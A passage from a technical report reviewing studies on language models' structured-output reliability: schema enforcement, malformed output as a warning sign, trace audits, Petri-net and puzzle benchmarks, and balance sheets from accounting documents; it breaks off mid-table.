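The study has a single independent author and covers two types of document, neither of which involves updating a state over several steps. The samples are small. With 40 trials, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 extends as high as 13% in prose and as low as 91% with required values. A model judge scored the prose and a program scored the JSON, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, although the judge agreed with a second judge in 93% of cases. These limitations can't explain a jump from 2% to 100%, but they make the other models' exact percentages less reliable.

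Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, provide independent support from a different task. They gave GPT-5 a seventh-century letter of political advice and asked it for evidence that the author favoured a legislature with two chambers. The letter contains none. When the prompt asked for 1 to 10 pieces of evidence, the model supplied 7.36 on average over 50 runs. When it asked for 0 to 10, the average was still 5.26. When the prompt also said that the model could reply that there was no evidence, all 50 runs gave none in the 0 to 10 version, and 49 of 50 gave none in the 1 to 10 version, even though that range excluded zero.

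Allowing an empty answer had much less effect than pointing out that it was allowed. This is a reason to describe a state record's escape value in the instructions as well as list it in the schema, although neither study compared the two directly.

The escape value also has to be distinguishable from data. Zero would be a poor choice for a depot's stock because it also means that the depot is empty. If the model enters "not stated" for C, every check that needs the figure should return "not available", as with the cell missing from Tuesday's row. This is inconvenient but accurate, because the source does not give the figure. A person can then look it up, which they would have no reason to do if the model had invented a value of 50.

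### Does enforcing a schema improve the content?

Even when the source does contain the answer, developers often enforce a schema to make the output more reliable. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested whether enforcement improves the content as well as the format. Four open models turned 300 restaurant orders into JSON records, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. An order counted as correct only if its status, items, sizes, changes and dietary restrictions all matched a prepared answer exactly.

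Ray (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Constraint Tax*, using models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Three models each answered 1,000 short puzzles, such as tracking the balls in a box or who holds a key. A somewhat larger model, Qwen 2.5 3B, answered the same kind of puzzles, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B also turned 200 requests into calendar entries. The table gives percentages from both studies.

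| Model and task | Valid, schema requested | Valid, schema enforced | Right, schema requested | Right, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, orders | 100 | 100 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, orders | 100 | 100 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, orders | 68.7 | 100 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, orders | 91.7 | 100 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, puzzles | 82.6 | 98.9 | 39.0 | 23.7 |
| Three smaller models, puzzles | 61.5 | 100 | 19.7 | 11.0 |
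| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, calendar | 100 | 100 | 91.5 | 48.0 |

Enforcement made no measurable difference to the two largest models, which produced valid records without it. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of valid records by 31.3 points but the share of correct orders by only 4.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 9.3, so the second gain could be chance. Accuracy changed much more in some categories. It rose from 20% to 63% on orders such as "no onions", but fell from 13% to 0% on orders where a change applied to only one of several items. Each of these categories has only 30 orders.

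These results look worse when judged by which errors a schema check would expose. Assuming no invalid record was counted as correct, 37.0% of Llama's orders were valid but wrong when the prompt only requested the schema. Enforcing the schema raised that share to 64.0%. The model made slightly fewer errors overall, but the schema check no longer exposed any of them. The same thing happened with the three smaller models in Ray's test, where the share of valid but wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

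Li's schema did include something like an escape value, since a model could mark an order as needing clarification or reject it for safety. The models often failed to use it. On average, the four models accepted 58.3% of orders for off-menu dishes without enforcement and 51.7% with it. Qwen3 30B accepted a burger with pineapple, which the menu doesn't offer. A program with a copy of the menu would catch that error, but not the same model's recording of "two vegan bowls, only one with avocado" as two bowls with avocado, because the menu allows both orders.

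The fall in accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0% on the calendar task is the largest in either study. Malformed output can't explain it, because every record was valid in both conditions. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 were wrong only in the duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. This narrow failure looks more like a quirk of one small model used with one schema and one piece of software than a general loss of ability. A rule limiting meetings to two hours would have caught the 180-minute error.

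The losses on the puzzles probably have a broader cause. The enforced schema had room only for the answer, and Ray argues that small models need to write out intermediate steps. A smaller test supports this. Four small models solved 26.8% of the puzzles when the schema had only an enforced answer field, 36.5% when it also had a field for a short explanation, and 40.7% when they reasoned freely first and put the answer into JSON afterwards. Each model was given only 20 puzzles of each kind, so the ranking is only suggestive.

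Even these results offer good arguments for enforcement. Right answers in malformed JSON are of little use to software that can't read them. When the prompt requested the schema, only 12.0% of the smaller models' puzzle answers were both right and valid, and enforcement lowered that share by just one percentage point. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with enforcement. In the ordering test, enforcement also reduced unsafe acceptances, such as accepting a dish that contains an allergen the customer had mentioned. They fell from 13.3% to 8.3% of Llama's orders and from 45.0% to 41.7% of Gemma's, and neither fall is likely to be due to chance. Still, enforcement hardly improved the values that Gemini 2.5 Flash took from meetings in the earlier experiment, and the evidence as a whole gives little reason to expect better content from a stricter format.

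### Twenty-four missing records

A stricter format can also change the kind of error a model makes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, gave models a flat list of records and asked them to rearrange it as nested JSON, for example with each address inside a package, each package inside a shipment, and so on up to the customer. The prompt contained every value and every rule, so a short program could have done the task perfectly. In one test with 48 records, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% of them in the right place.

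One cause was that Gemma closed a container too early. In a later test, each output had two customers with 24 records apiece. In 14 of the 24 outputs, Gemma wrote the bracket that ends the whole list of customers right after the first customer, then put the second customer outside the list. All the data were still there, and a program that checked the structure would have found the second customer in the wrong place.

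The researchers then enforced a grammar that allowed nothing outside the list of customers. Of those 14 outputs, one became correct and 13 lost the second customer, with all 24 records. The grammar still lets the model close the list too early but prevents it from continuing afterwards, so the model stops. On a second structure with the same number of levels but different branching, 23 of 24 outputs lost a customer in this way. The grammar had replaced an exposed error with a concealed one, because a list with one customer is valid.

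Once the grammar required exactly two customers, Gemma got all 24 outputs right on both structures. The required number works like a control total that the software applies while the model is writing. It has to come from the source and be correct. If the grammar required two customers and the source had only one, the model would have to invent the other, just as GPT-5.5 invented themes to fill a list.

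For another model, Ministral 3 8B, the grammar alone corrected all the errors. Ministral tended to leave a container open and write the next group inside it. With the grammar, correct outputs rose from 22 to 24 of 24 on one structure and from 0 to 24 of 24 on the other, and no data was lost. That is the best result for enforcement in any of these studies. Whether a grammar corrects an error or hides it seems to depend on what the model can still write once the grammar forbids the wrong continuation.

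Zhang and colleagues also found a fix that needs no grammar. They sorted the input to match the order of the output, and had the model write each record separately under its full path (customer, order, shipment and so on) so that a program could do the nesting. Together, these changes took three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from at most 3 correct outputs out of 48 each to all 48.

### Malformed output as a warning

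Enforcing the format removes every answer that breaks it, including refusals and misplaced records that would have alerted somebody to a problem. Some developers instead treat a malformed answer as a sign that the model has gone wrong. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

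In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. Each call therefore amounted to updating a small state record. For each step, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded any answer that broke the required format or was longer than 750 tokens, and asked again. Using GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model, the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

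If the model is right with probability *p* on each try, the tries are independent and all wrong answers agree with one another, then the answer that first leads by *k* votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.999, the chance of a wrong result is about one in a billion. With *p* = 0.9, it is one in 730. A single step on which the model fails a tenth of the time is therefore riskier than a million ordinary steps together. The system has to keep the model from repeatedly making the same mistake, and discarding suspicious answers is meant to help.

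There is good evidence that long answers are more often wrong. Answers over roughly 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues also compared a program that repaired malformed answers with one that discarded them. Repairing led to more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, but the comparison covers only two votes per step, so it doesn't show whether the full run would have failed with repairs.

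Whether discarding helps depends on how often malformed answers are wrong. Let *m* be the share of answers that are malformed, *e*ₘ the error rate among them and *e*ᵥ the error rate among valid answers. If a program can repair the format without changing the content, the overall error rate is

(1 − *m*)*e*ᵥ + *m e*ₘ.

If a system discards malformed answers and asks again until it gets a valid one, its error rate is *e*ᵥ, the error rate among valid answers, provided that later answers resemble the first. So discarding improves accuracy only when *e*ₘ, the error rate among malformed answers, is greater than *e*ᵥ.

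Malformed answers aren't always more likely to be wrong. Accuracy for malformed and valid answers can be calculated from Ray's figures for prompted JSON on the three smaller models. Across all the puzzles, 20% of answers in each group were right. In the arithmetic puzzles, 43% of malformed answers were right, compared with only 10% of valid ones, perhaps because the models broke the format by writing out their working. Discarding the malformed answers there would have raised the error rate from 68% to 90%. In the logic puzzles, however, only 14% of malformed answers were right, compared with 82% of valid ones.

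A format error can also be a habit. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked nine models for JSON and validated the raw responses. The most common failure was a code fence, a row of punctuation marks that sets off the JSON as a block of code. Claude Haiku 4.5 added one to all 475 of its first attempts, so its fences couldn't distinguish good records from bad ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fenced 41 responses, of which 4 (9.8%) had another fault. Of its 272 unfenced responses, 26 (9.6%) failed validation, so its fenced responses were about as likely to have other faults as its unfenced ones. Verma checked only whether the records followed the schema, so fenced and unfenced records might still differ in how often their values are correct.

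Of 681 fenced responses from all models, only 48.0% passed validation after a program stripped the fence. Most of the others contained text that was too long for its field. The validator stopped at the first problem, so it had reported only that it couldn't read the JSON. Software that repairs a format error should therefore rerun every check on the repaired record.

Before enforcing a schema, a developer could sample some answers without it and check both the malformed and the valid ones against the source. If the malformed answers are wrong more often, enforcement would remove a useful warning, and discarding them may be better than enforcing the schema when each answer is short and easy to regenerate. If they are right just as often, enforcement or a simple repair loses little.

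A schema can also leave room for refusals, the most useful kind of malformed answer. On the support tickets without a transcript, Opus 4.8 ignored the required fields and returned its own small JSON object with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman proposes training models to respond like this. A developer could add such an object to the schema as an alternative to the full record. Enforced decoding would then still allow refusals, and a program could count them. The smaller open models seldom used the escape values they already had, so they might not use this option either.

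## Audits of step-by-step traces: skipped steps, wrong sums and wrong rules

A model can write a record that fits its schema and copy every value correctly, but still skip a step, add wrongly or apply the wrong rule between rows. Researchers look for these mistakes by auditing traces, the steps a model writes on the way to an answer. An audit here is a small program that tests one property of a trace, such as whether its points add up to the stated total.

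### Audits of medical scores

Leng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its steps as named functions. Its traces look like Python code, but no computer executes them, and the model writes every output itself. Each task has a small vocabulary of step names, so a program can easily find every step of a given kind.

One task was to calculate medical scores by adding up points from separate rules. A simplified score for stroke risk might give 1 point for high blood pressure, 1 for diabetes, 2 for an earlier stroke and 2 for being 75 or older (1 for being 65 to 74). A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes but no earlier stroke then scores 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 4. One audit checked whether a trace had one evaluation step per rule, and another checked the addition. The last column of the table follows from the other three.

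| Audit | Traces that fail | Right answers among these | Right answers among the rest | Share of all wrong answers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% | about 20% |
| Points add up | 20.3% | 26% | 48% | about 27% |

Traces that failed an audit were right only about half as often as those that passed it, so the audits do find real errors. But for each audit, over half of the traces that passed also had a wrong answer. Even if no trace failed both, the two audits together would flag at most about 46% of the wrong answers.

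The stroke score shows how other errors pass both audits. If the model skips the diabetes step, the trace has three steps instead of four and fails the first audit. If the model writes 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 5, the trace fails the second. But if it gives the 78-year-old 1 point for age, which would be correct for a 70-year-old, the total is 3 and the trace passes both audits. The trace also passes both if the model overlooks the diabetes in the patient's notes and enters 0. A program with the official table of points would catch the wrong points for age, because the trace contains the age, but only a comparison with the notes would catch the missed diabetes.

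In the notation used above for planted errors, *s* is the share of a model's real errors that break a given rule. A program that adds correctly catches every wrong sum, so these results estimate *s*. It is roughly 0.2 for missing steps and 0.27 for sums, counting only errors that led to a wrong answer. The estimates apply to one small model from 2025. A stronger model would probably make fewer addition errors, leaving a larger share of its errors for other checks to find.

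To find missing steps, the audit needs a list of rules from the published score. If the program took the list from the model's own trace, it would miss any rule the model omitted, just as Qwen3-8B's own count of 19 rows hid the missing cycling result.

Leng and colleagues also tried audits that aren't written by hand, in which a statistical model learns which patterns of steps are common and flags traces with unusual ones. Like a soft rule in official statistics, such an audit marks a trace only as suspicious. They report that these audits also help to flag probable errors. The audits seem less suited to catching wrong rules, because a mistake repeated in every trace becomes part of the usual pattern.

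### Arithmetic that fails harmlessly

About 49% of the traces on medical formulas failed an arithmetic audit, but failure did not predict a wrong answer. Leng and colleagues explain that the audit required exact equality, while the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance.

Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. For someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall, a model might write 1.75² = 3.06 and 70 / 3.06 = 22.9. Both results are rounded, so the trace fails an exact check twice, although the answer is only about 0.2% above the exact index of 22.857. The stroke score uses only small whole numbers, which need no rounding, so a sum that doesn't match is a real mistake.

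An audit could instead accept any written result that differs from the recomputed value by no more than half a unit in its last digit. The square of 1.75 is 3.0625, which is within 0.005 of 3.06, and 70 / 3.06 is within 0.05 of 22.9, so both steps would pass. A result of 23.9 would still fail. The same remedy applies to company accounts stated in whole millions.

### Wrong firings in a Petri net

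A wrong sum is easy to recognise because everyone agrees on the rules of addition, but a program can detect a wrong update rule only if it has the correct one for comparison. Researchers therefore use artificial tasks with fully specified rules, and Petri nets are among the most flexible of these.

A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. For each transition, the net specifies how many tokens it takes from each place and how many it adds. A transition can fire only if every place has enough tokens for it. Write *M*(*p*) for the number of tokens in place *p*, *W*(*p*, *t*) for the number that transition *t* takes from it and *W*(*t*, *p*) for the number that *t* adds. After *t* fires, the place holds

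*M*′(*p*) = *M*(*p*) − *W*(*p*, *t*) + *W*(*t*, *p*).

The list of token counts at one moment is a marking, which corresponds to a row of a state record.

This example has three places, P, Q and R, and a transition *t* that removes one token from P and one from Q and adds two to R. The total number of tokens never changes. Neither does P − Q, because each firing takes one token from each of them. The table shows one correct and two wrong firings from the same starting point.

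| | P | Q | R | Total | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct firing | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Adds only one token to R | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Takes both tokens from P | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The constant total exposes the missing token but not the two tokens from P. The second invariant exposes those.

If the net also has a transition *u* that removes two tokens from P and adds two to R, the program has to drop the check that P − Q is constant, because *u* lowers it by 2. The last row of the table is then what *u* would produce. If the task calls for *t* and the model fires *u*, every check that uses only the markings will pass.

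In any net, an invariant has to hold whichever transition fires, so it can catch a transition that the model carries out badly but not a correct firing of the wrong transition. Replay catches the wrong choice if the program knows that *t* was due. If the model wrote "fire *u*" in its own log, replay passes as well, for the reasons given in "Which errors a check can detect in principle".

A model may also fire a transition that lacks the tokens it needs. After the correct firing, Q is empty, so *t* can't fire again. If the model fires it anyway, the next row is 1, −1, 4. Both of the original invariants still hold, and only the range check fails, because of the negative number. The range check can miss the mistake when a transition needs a token that it immediately returns. If the place that holds this token is empty and the model fires the transition anyway, the formula gives 0 − 1 + 1 = 0,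 which is a valid count. Replay exposes this only if the program tests whether each transition can fire before it applies the formula.

### How recent models fail

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about Petri nets at three levels of difficulty, with 1,600 questions at each. Some questions are about the smallest number of firings that will put a given number of tokens in a place, and others are about how many different markings the net can reach within a set number of firings. The rest are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the net can get stuck. A solver supplies the exact answers. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at its highest reasoning effort, with 96.4% on the easy questions and 77.8% on the hard ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 71.8% on the hard ones, and guessing would score about 25%.

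The researchers took up to three incorrect traces for each combination of model setting, difficulty, task and answer type, for a total of 2,960. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to the solver, looked for where each trace first failed. The researchers drew up five categories from its descriptions, and a fresh agent then sorted all the cases again. The checks in the table are this report's interpretation of what each kind of failure would leave in a written record.

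| Earliest failure | Example | Would an invariant catch it? | Would replay under the official net catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition semantics | Misses an arrow in the net, or moves the wrong number of tokens | Only if a constant total changes | Yes |
| Behaviour search | Finds a route of nine firings when seven are enough | No | No |
| Property inference | Concludes from a few firings that the net can never get stuck | No | No |
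| Solution aggregation | Counts the same marking twice | No | No, but a program can recount the listed markings |
| Answer emission | Reasons its way to 7 and answers 8 | No | No, but a comparison with the last step exposes it |

Transition-semantics errors are the closest errors here to a wrong update rule. They are the most common cause of failure on questions about the smallest number of firings, where the model has to follow one long sequence and keep the marking up to date. Questions about the number of reachable markings produce many more aggregation errors.

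Replay doesn't expose failures of search or inference, because every row can be correct. A route of nine firings replays without error even when a route of seven exists. The state record contains only what the model tried, so only a program that explores the rest of the net will find the shorter route.

When models reasoned for longer, the sample contained fewer failures of search, inference and aggregation, but about as many errors of transition semantics. Koussios and colleagues cautiously suggest that extra effort helps more with planning than with bookkeeping. Another reason for caution is that the sample included at most three failures per combination. A model that made 100 transition errors at medium effort and 10 at high effort could contribute three both times. The sample therefore gives some evidence about the mix of errors that remain, but little about how common each kind is.

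Most of the labels also come from one of the models under test. Some evidence supports them, since the agent assigned no property-inference errors to the two tasks that require no such inference.

"Transition semantics" covers both misreading the net and misapplying the firing rule, so the category doesn't separate copying errors from rule errors. Misreading may play a part, since four models did somewhat better with formats more explicit than the standard prompt's compact list. On medium questions, their average rose from 40.1% to 45.5% with JSON and 46.5% with an XML format for Petri nets. The task where transition errors dominate was by far the most sensitive to the format. Koussios and colleagues attribute this to the kind of search the task needs, but it could also be that models overlook fewer arrows when the text spells them out.

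On the same task, nearly all models gave answers that were too low. A model that forgets to remove tokens would make this mistake, because the target then seems closer than it is. Forgetting to remove tokens usually changes the total, so checking an invariant would have a good chance of catching the error in a net like the one above. But many nets create or destroy tokens in normal operation, so they may have no constant total to check.

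### Moves that break no visible rule

Puzzles can test separately whether a model knows the current state and whether it knows the rule for changing it. *FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities with Sudoku and three other puzzles. In one task, the model judged whether a partly solved puzzle could still be solved. In the other, it made the next move, which in Sudoku means adding one digit or, at a dead end, taking one back. For the second task, the researchers told the model whether the position was solvable, so that misjudging it couldn't cause a wrong move.

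The models are from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. On Sudoku, OpenAI's o1 judged 81.0% of positions correctly and made 70.2% of moves correctly. The gap was much wider for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on graph colouring, where no two connected points may have the same colour. It judged 92.6% of positions correctly but made only 46.4% of moves correctly.

Different mistakes in Sudoku moves need different checks. If a model puts a second 4 in a row, the new grid breaks an invariant, and a program can find the error by checking that grid alone against the rules. If the model fills in two cells at once, the new grid may satisfy every rule, and the program has to check the transition from the previous grid to see that the move was illegal. If the model moves to a position that has no solution, the grid and the move can both be legal, and only a search through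 the remaining possibilities exposes the mistake.

Chen and colleagues also examined by hand the mistakes o1 made in judging positions. The largest group, 39.2%, came from misreading the information in the puzzle. According to one clue, the chocolate piece, Joey's cake and the $125 cake were three different cakes, but o1 gave Joey the $125 cake. In another 11.8%, the model applied a constraint that didn't exist. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 51 mistakes, so they are rough, but they suggest that misreading a rule was more common for this model than inventing one. A program would reject Joey's $125 cake only if it had its own coded version of the clue.

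### Following a rule without knowing what matters

*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tests models on machines that change state in response to inputs. The prompt contains all the transition rules, and the model must write the output and the next state for each input. The table gives the percentage of single steps that were right and the percentage of traces with every step right.

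| Model | Steps right | Traces entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with extended reasoning | 77.8 | 77.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.3 | 36.2 |

The two DeepSeek V3.2 rows have almost the same share of correct steps but very different shares of correct traces. Without extended reasoning, the model made scattered mistakes that left most of its traces incorrect. With extended reasoning, nearly every trace was either entirely correct or scored zero. Holzer and colleagues gave zero to any response that their program couldn't read, which is the most likely explanation for this second pattern. A step score of 78% can therefore result from frequent wrong transitions, or from averaging nearly perfect readable responses with unreadable ones that scored zero.

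Replaying the trace under the official rules would catch every wrong transition here. An invariant usually wouldn't help, because the states are names such as "idle" or "review", which can't be added up. A program could check that each name is on the permitted list, but it would miss a wrong state that is also on the list.

The models did much worse when asked which inputs had been necessary for an output. On steps where at least one input mattered, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was only 32.1%. In one example, a code-review program puts a change on hold whenever the reviewer hasn't approved it, whatever the test results, so the missing approval is the only necessary cause. Models tended to list inputs that made no difference, and this error accounted for over 94% of the wrong steps in models without extended reasoning.

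If a record has a column for reasons, it can give a wrong reason for a correct state. A model might write "on hold because the tests passed and the reviewer did not approve". The state is right and replay passes, but the test result is irrelevant, so someone who learns the rule from that column would get it wrong. A program with the official machine can test the reason by changing the test result and running the step again. If the state is still "on hold", the test result wasn't a cause.

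### A rule too simple to misunderstand

A model can also fail to carry out a rule that it has surely learned. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), Dai and Fan asked more than a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols, such as a line of a's separated by commas. The rule is to add 1 for each symbol, and the model returns a single number.

Every model counted reliably up to some length and then failed abruptly. Beyond its limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often jumped to numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far away. Across the models, wrong answers clustered on multiples of 10 and 100. Reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens as the ordinary versions but could count little or no further. In a harder version of the task, models counted only the records that met a condition, and the best model was reliable up to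 416 matches.

The same model applies the rule perfectly to shorter lines, so misreading or misunderstanding it can't explain this pattern. Dai and Fan conclude that models track the count with a limited set of internal states and guess when these run out. The results show that a correct short record is weak evidence about a longer one. The models didn't write a running count, so it's unclear how well they would do if they numbered every item.

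An invariant cannot check a lone count because there is no other value to compare it with, but code can count the symbols again. Where the source is no longer available, a soft rule that flags suspiciously round numbers might help.

GPT-5.4 mini made more counting errors when it had to answer a reasoning or coding question at the same time than when the prompt contained a similar amount of irrelevant code. Keeping a second count interfered less than answering a question. A model that tracks totals internally while solving a problem is in a similar position, which is a good reason to have code track them instead.

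### When the answer doesn't match the record

A model can get every step right and still give a wrong answer. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested five models on chains of logical operations with unfamiliar names, using up to 8,100 problems per model. Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on chains of seven operations, and the written reasoning was correct in all 31. The reasoning was also correct in 17 of the 19 errors on chains that mixed operators.

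This kind of mistake accounted for 15.7% of o1's errors in the analysis by Chen and colleagues, and it is the "answer emission" category in PetriBench.

Suppose the depot record correctly ends with 46 crates at C, but the model answers 61, which is Tuesday's figure. The record passes both replay and a comparison with the source because it contains no error. A program that compares the answer with the last row finds the mismatch, but it needs a specification of which cell the question is about or how to calculate the answer from the row. This is trivial for "How many crates does C hold?", but for "Should C order more stock?" someone has to supply a rule.

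Having the program read the answer from the record would keep the two from differing, and it would have corrected all 31 of Sonnet 4's errors. However, 26% of the medical traces with a wrong sum still ended in the right answer. Two mistakes may have cancelled out in some of these traces, and in others the model may have reached its answer without using the sum it wrote. Taking the answer from the written sum would have made some of those answers wrong. A mismatch shows that the record or the answer is wrong but not which, so developers should keep both where practical and check again when they differ.

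### When the record didn't produce the answer

A match doesn't prove that the model used the record. Models can ignore even an accurate record, as they did in the experiment with locked files. One model might fill in the depot record and read 46 from the last row, while another might settle on 46 some other way and then write a correct record to go with it. Both would write the same text, so checking the record can't distinguish them. An experimenter can learn more by editing the record and seeing whether the answer changes.

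*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on prose reasoning, with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers separately changed the reasoning steps and the line that states the answer, giving four combinations. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model then gave the right answer, and the percentage in which it repeated the wrong one from the answer line.

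| Reasoning steps | Answer line | Right answer, 3B | Repeats the wrong line, 3B | Right answer, 8B | Repeats the wrong line, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | – | 98.7 | – |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 56 | 35.3 | 64.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 95 | 4.7 | 92.0 |

Corrupting the steps lowered the models' scores by 5 points or less when the answer line was correct, while a wrong answer line lowered them by 60 points or more even when the steps were correct. The models mostly copied the stated answer, but the steps had some influence. Correct steps reduced how often the models repeated a wrong answer line, from 95% to 56% in the smaller model and from 92.0% to 64.7% in the larger.

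A fair test of whether a model uses its reasoning steps has to remove the answer line or change it separately from the steps. If an experimenter corrupts the steps but leaves the answer in place, the model can give that answer without using the steps, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that it barely uses its reasoning.

In a state record, the last row serves much the same purpose as the answer line. A model that reads only the last row is using the record as intended, since that row should hold everything it needs. A better experiment would therefore change an early cell, such as A's opening stock, delete the rows after it and let the model continue. If the model carries the new figure through to the answer, it is using the record, but if it returns to the original figure, it is working from the source or from memory. Even a clear result would apply only to the edited runs, because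 the model might have reached its answer differently in the original run.

A further difficulty is that some models reason in hidden text before they write their visible answer. Koussios and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol with and without an instruction to reason step by step in the visible text. At medium effort it scored 54.3% with the instruction and 56.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When they switched off the hidden reasoning, the scores fell to 25.7% and 24.2%, close to guessing, even though some of the visible traces were as long as before or longer. These traces often included intermediate counts without any calculation. This model's accuracy evidently depended mostly on its hidden reasoning, which an experimenter who edits only the visible record leaves unchanged.

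## Ledgers that models must balance

Accounting has a strong invariant and source documents that anyone can reread, so the same work can contain both exposed and concealed errors. Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction as a journal entry that debits one account and credits another by the same amount. Adding the entries to the opening balances gives the balance sheet, where assets must equal liabilities plus equity (the owners' share).

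### From invoices to a balance sheet

In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested six models on this whole process. Each of the 710 cases gives the model an invented business's opening balances, a list of permitted accounts, and a bundle of documents such as invoices, contracts and bank statements. Some documents are distractors that should produce no entry, and the hardest cases have 25 to 35 documents. The model returns a final balance sheet, journal entries that cite their supporting documents by number, and a code if the documents contradict one another.

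People wrote the business scenarios and accounting policies, and a program combined them and calculated the correct answers. The documents agree in 480 cases. The other 230 each contain one of 23 kinds of contradiction, such as an invoice that charges no tax on the basis of an expired certificate. The correct answer in those cases is only the code, without entries or a balance sheet. A certified accountant reviewed a smaller set of 143 cases, which included at least one of every type, and rejected none.

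In one case, a manufacturer buys materials for £37,480.16 when the pound is worth $1.3234 and pays when it is worth $1.3720. The correct ledger has 23 entries, three of which record this purchase and its payment.

| Event | Debit | Credit | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Raw materials | Owed to suppliers | $49,601.24 |
| Payment of the debt | Owed to suppliers | Cash | $49,601.24 |
| Cost of the higher rate | Exchange loss | Cash | $1,821.54 |

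Suppose a model uses the later rate for the purchase as well. It records both the materials and the debt at $51,422.78, pays the debt in full, and books no loss. Raw materials and equity are then both $1,821.54 too high. Total assets come to $721,448.66 instead of $719,627.12, but they still equal liabilities plus equity. The cash balance also agrees with the bank statement, because $51,422.78 left the account either way.

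As in a trial balance, equal debits and credits can't expose such an error. The model's final balance sheet is different because the model has to add up all the entries itself and can add them wrongly.

### Reported and replayed balance sheets

FinBalance therefore scores balance sheets in two ways. The first score is the share of cases where the model's reported sheet matches the correct one to the cent. For the second, a program rebuilds the sheet by applying the model's journal entries to the opening balances, then compares the result with the correct sheet. This is the same kind of replay described for the depots, with the journal as the log of events.

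The table gives percentages for the 480 cases without a contradiction. The last column compares the number of entries the model wrote, right or wrong, with the number it should have written.

| Model | Reported sheet right | Replayed sheet right | Gap in points | Entries written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5 | 46.3 | −0.2 | 91 |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5 | 54.8 | 31.3 | 94 |
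| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7 | 47.3 | 40.6 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9 | 29.2 | 26.3 | 53 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3 | 30.2 | 29.0 | 94 |

For the last four models, the gap is 26 to 41 points. In at least that share of cases, the model's entries led to the right balance sheet but the model reported a wrong one. Replaying the entries exposes all of these errors without anyone opening a document, because the reported sheet disagrees with the journal. DeepSeek Chat's entries produced a correct sheet in about 227 cases, but the model reported a correct one in about 32.

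GPT-5 has no gap between the two averages, but its reported sheet is still wrong in more than half the cases. Tumpati and colleagues call the model "comparatively self-consistent". If its wrong sheets follow from its wrong entries, replaying the entries reproduces those sheets and conceals the errors. The averages don't quite establish this, because two wrong sheets for the same case may differ from each other, but they do show that correcting GPT-5's addition would barely improve its results.

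Grok-4.3 has a small gap for another reason. It wrote only 40% of the expected number of journal entries, and its balance sheet mostly omits the same transactions. If a model omits a $5,000 purchase on credit from both, materials and debts are each $5,000 too low. The sheet still balances and matches the replay, just as the depot record balanced without Monday's transfer.

GPT-5 ran with a low level of reasoning, while the other five models ran with none and had to total a long journal without any intermediate steps. The large gaps between the models may therefore reflect that setting more than the models themselves, and newer models that reason at length would presumably add better. If a program had done the adding for all six, Gemini 3 Flash would have come first and DeepSeek Chat would have finished slightly ahead of GPT-5.

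From the easiest cases to the hardest, the accuracy of Gemini's reported sheet fell from 88% to zero, while that of its replayed sheet fell from 100% to 46%. On some topics, the models usually made errors in the entries themselves. On foreign exchange, the replayed sheet was right in 8% of cases for Gemini and GPT-5 and in none for the other four models, although each topic has few cases.

### Which check would catch each error

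Tumpati and colleagues also counted the errors in Gemini's entries. None of these errors makes debits and credits unequal, and replay detects none of them if the model carries them into its balance sheet. The last column of the table is inferred from how each error changes the journal, since the study didn't test these checks.

| Error in an entry | Count | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
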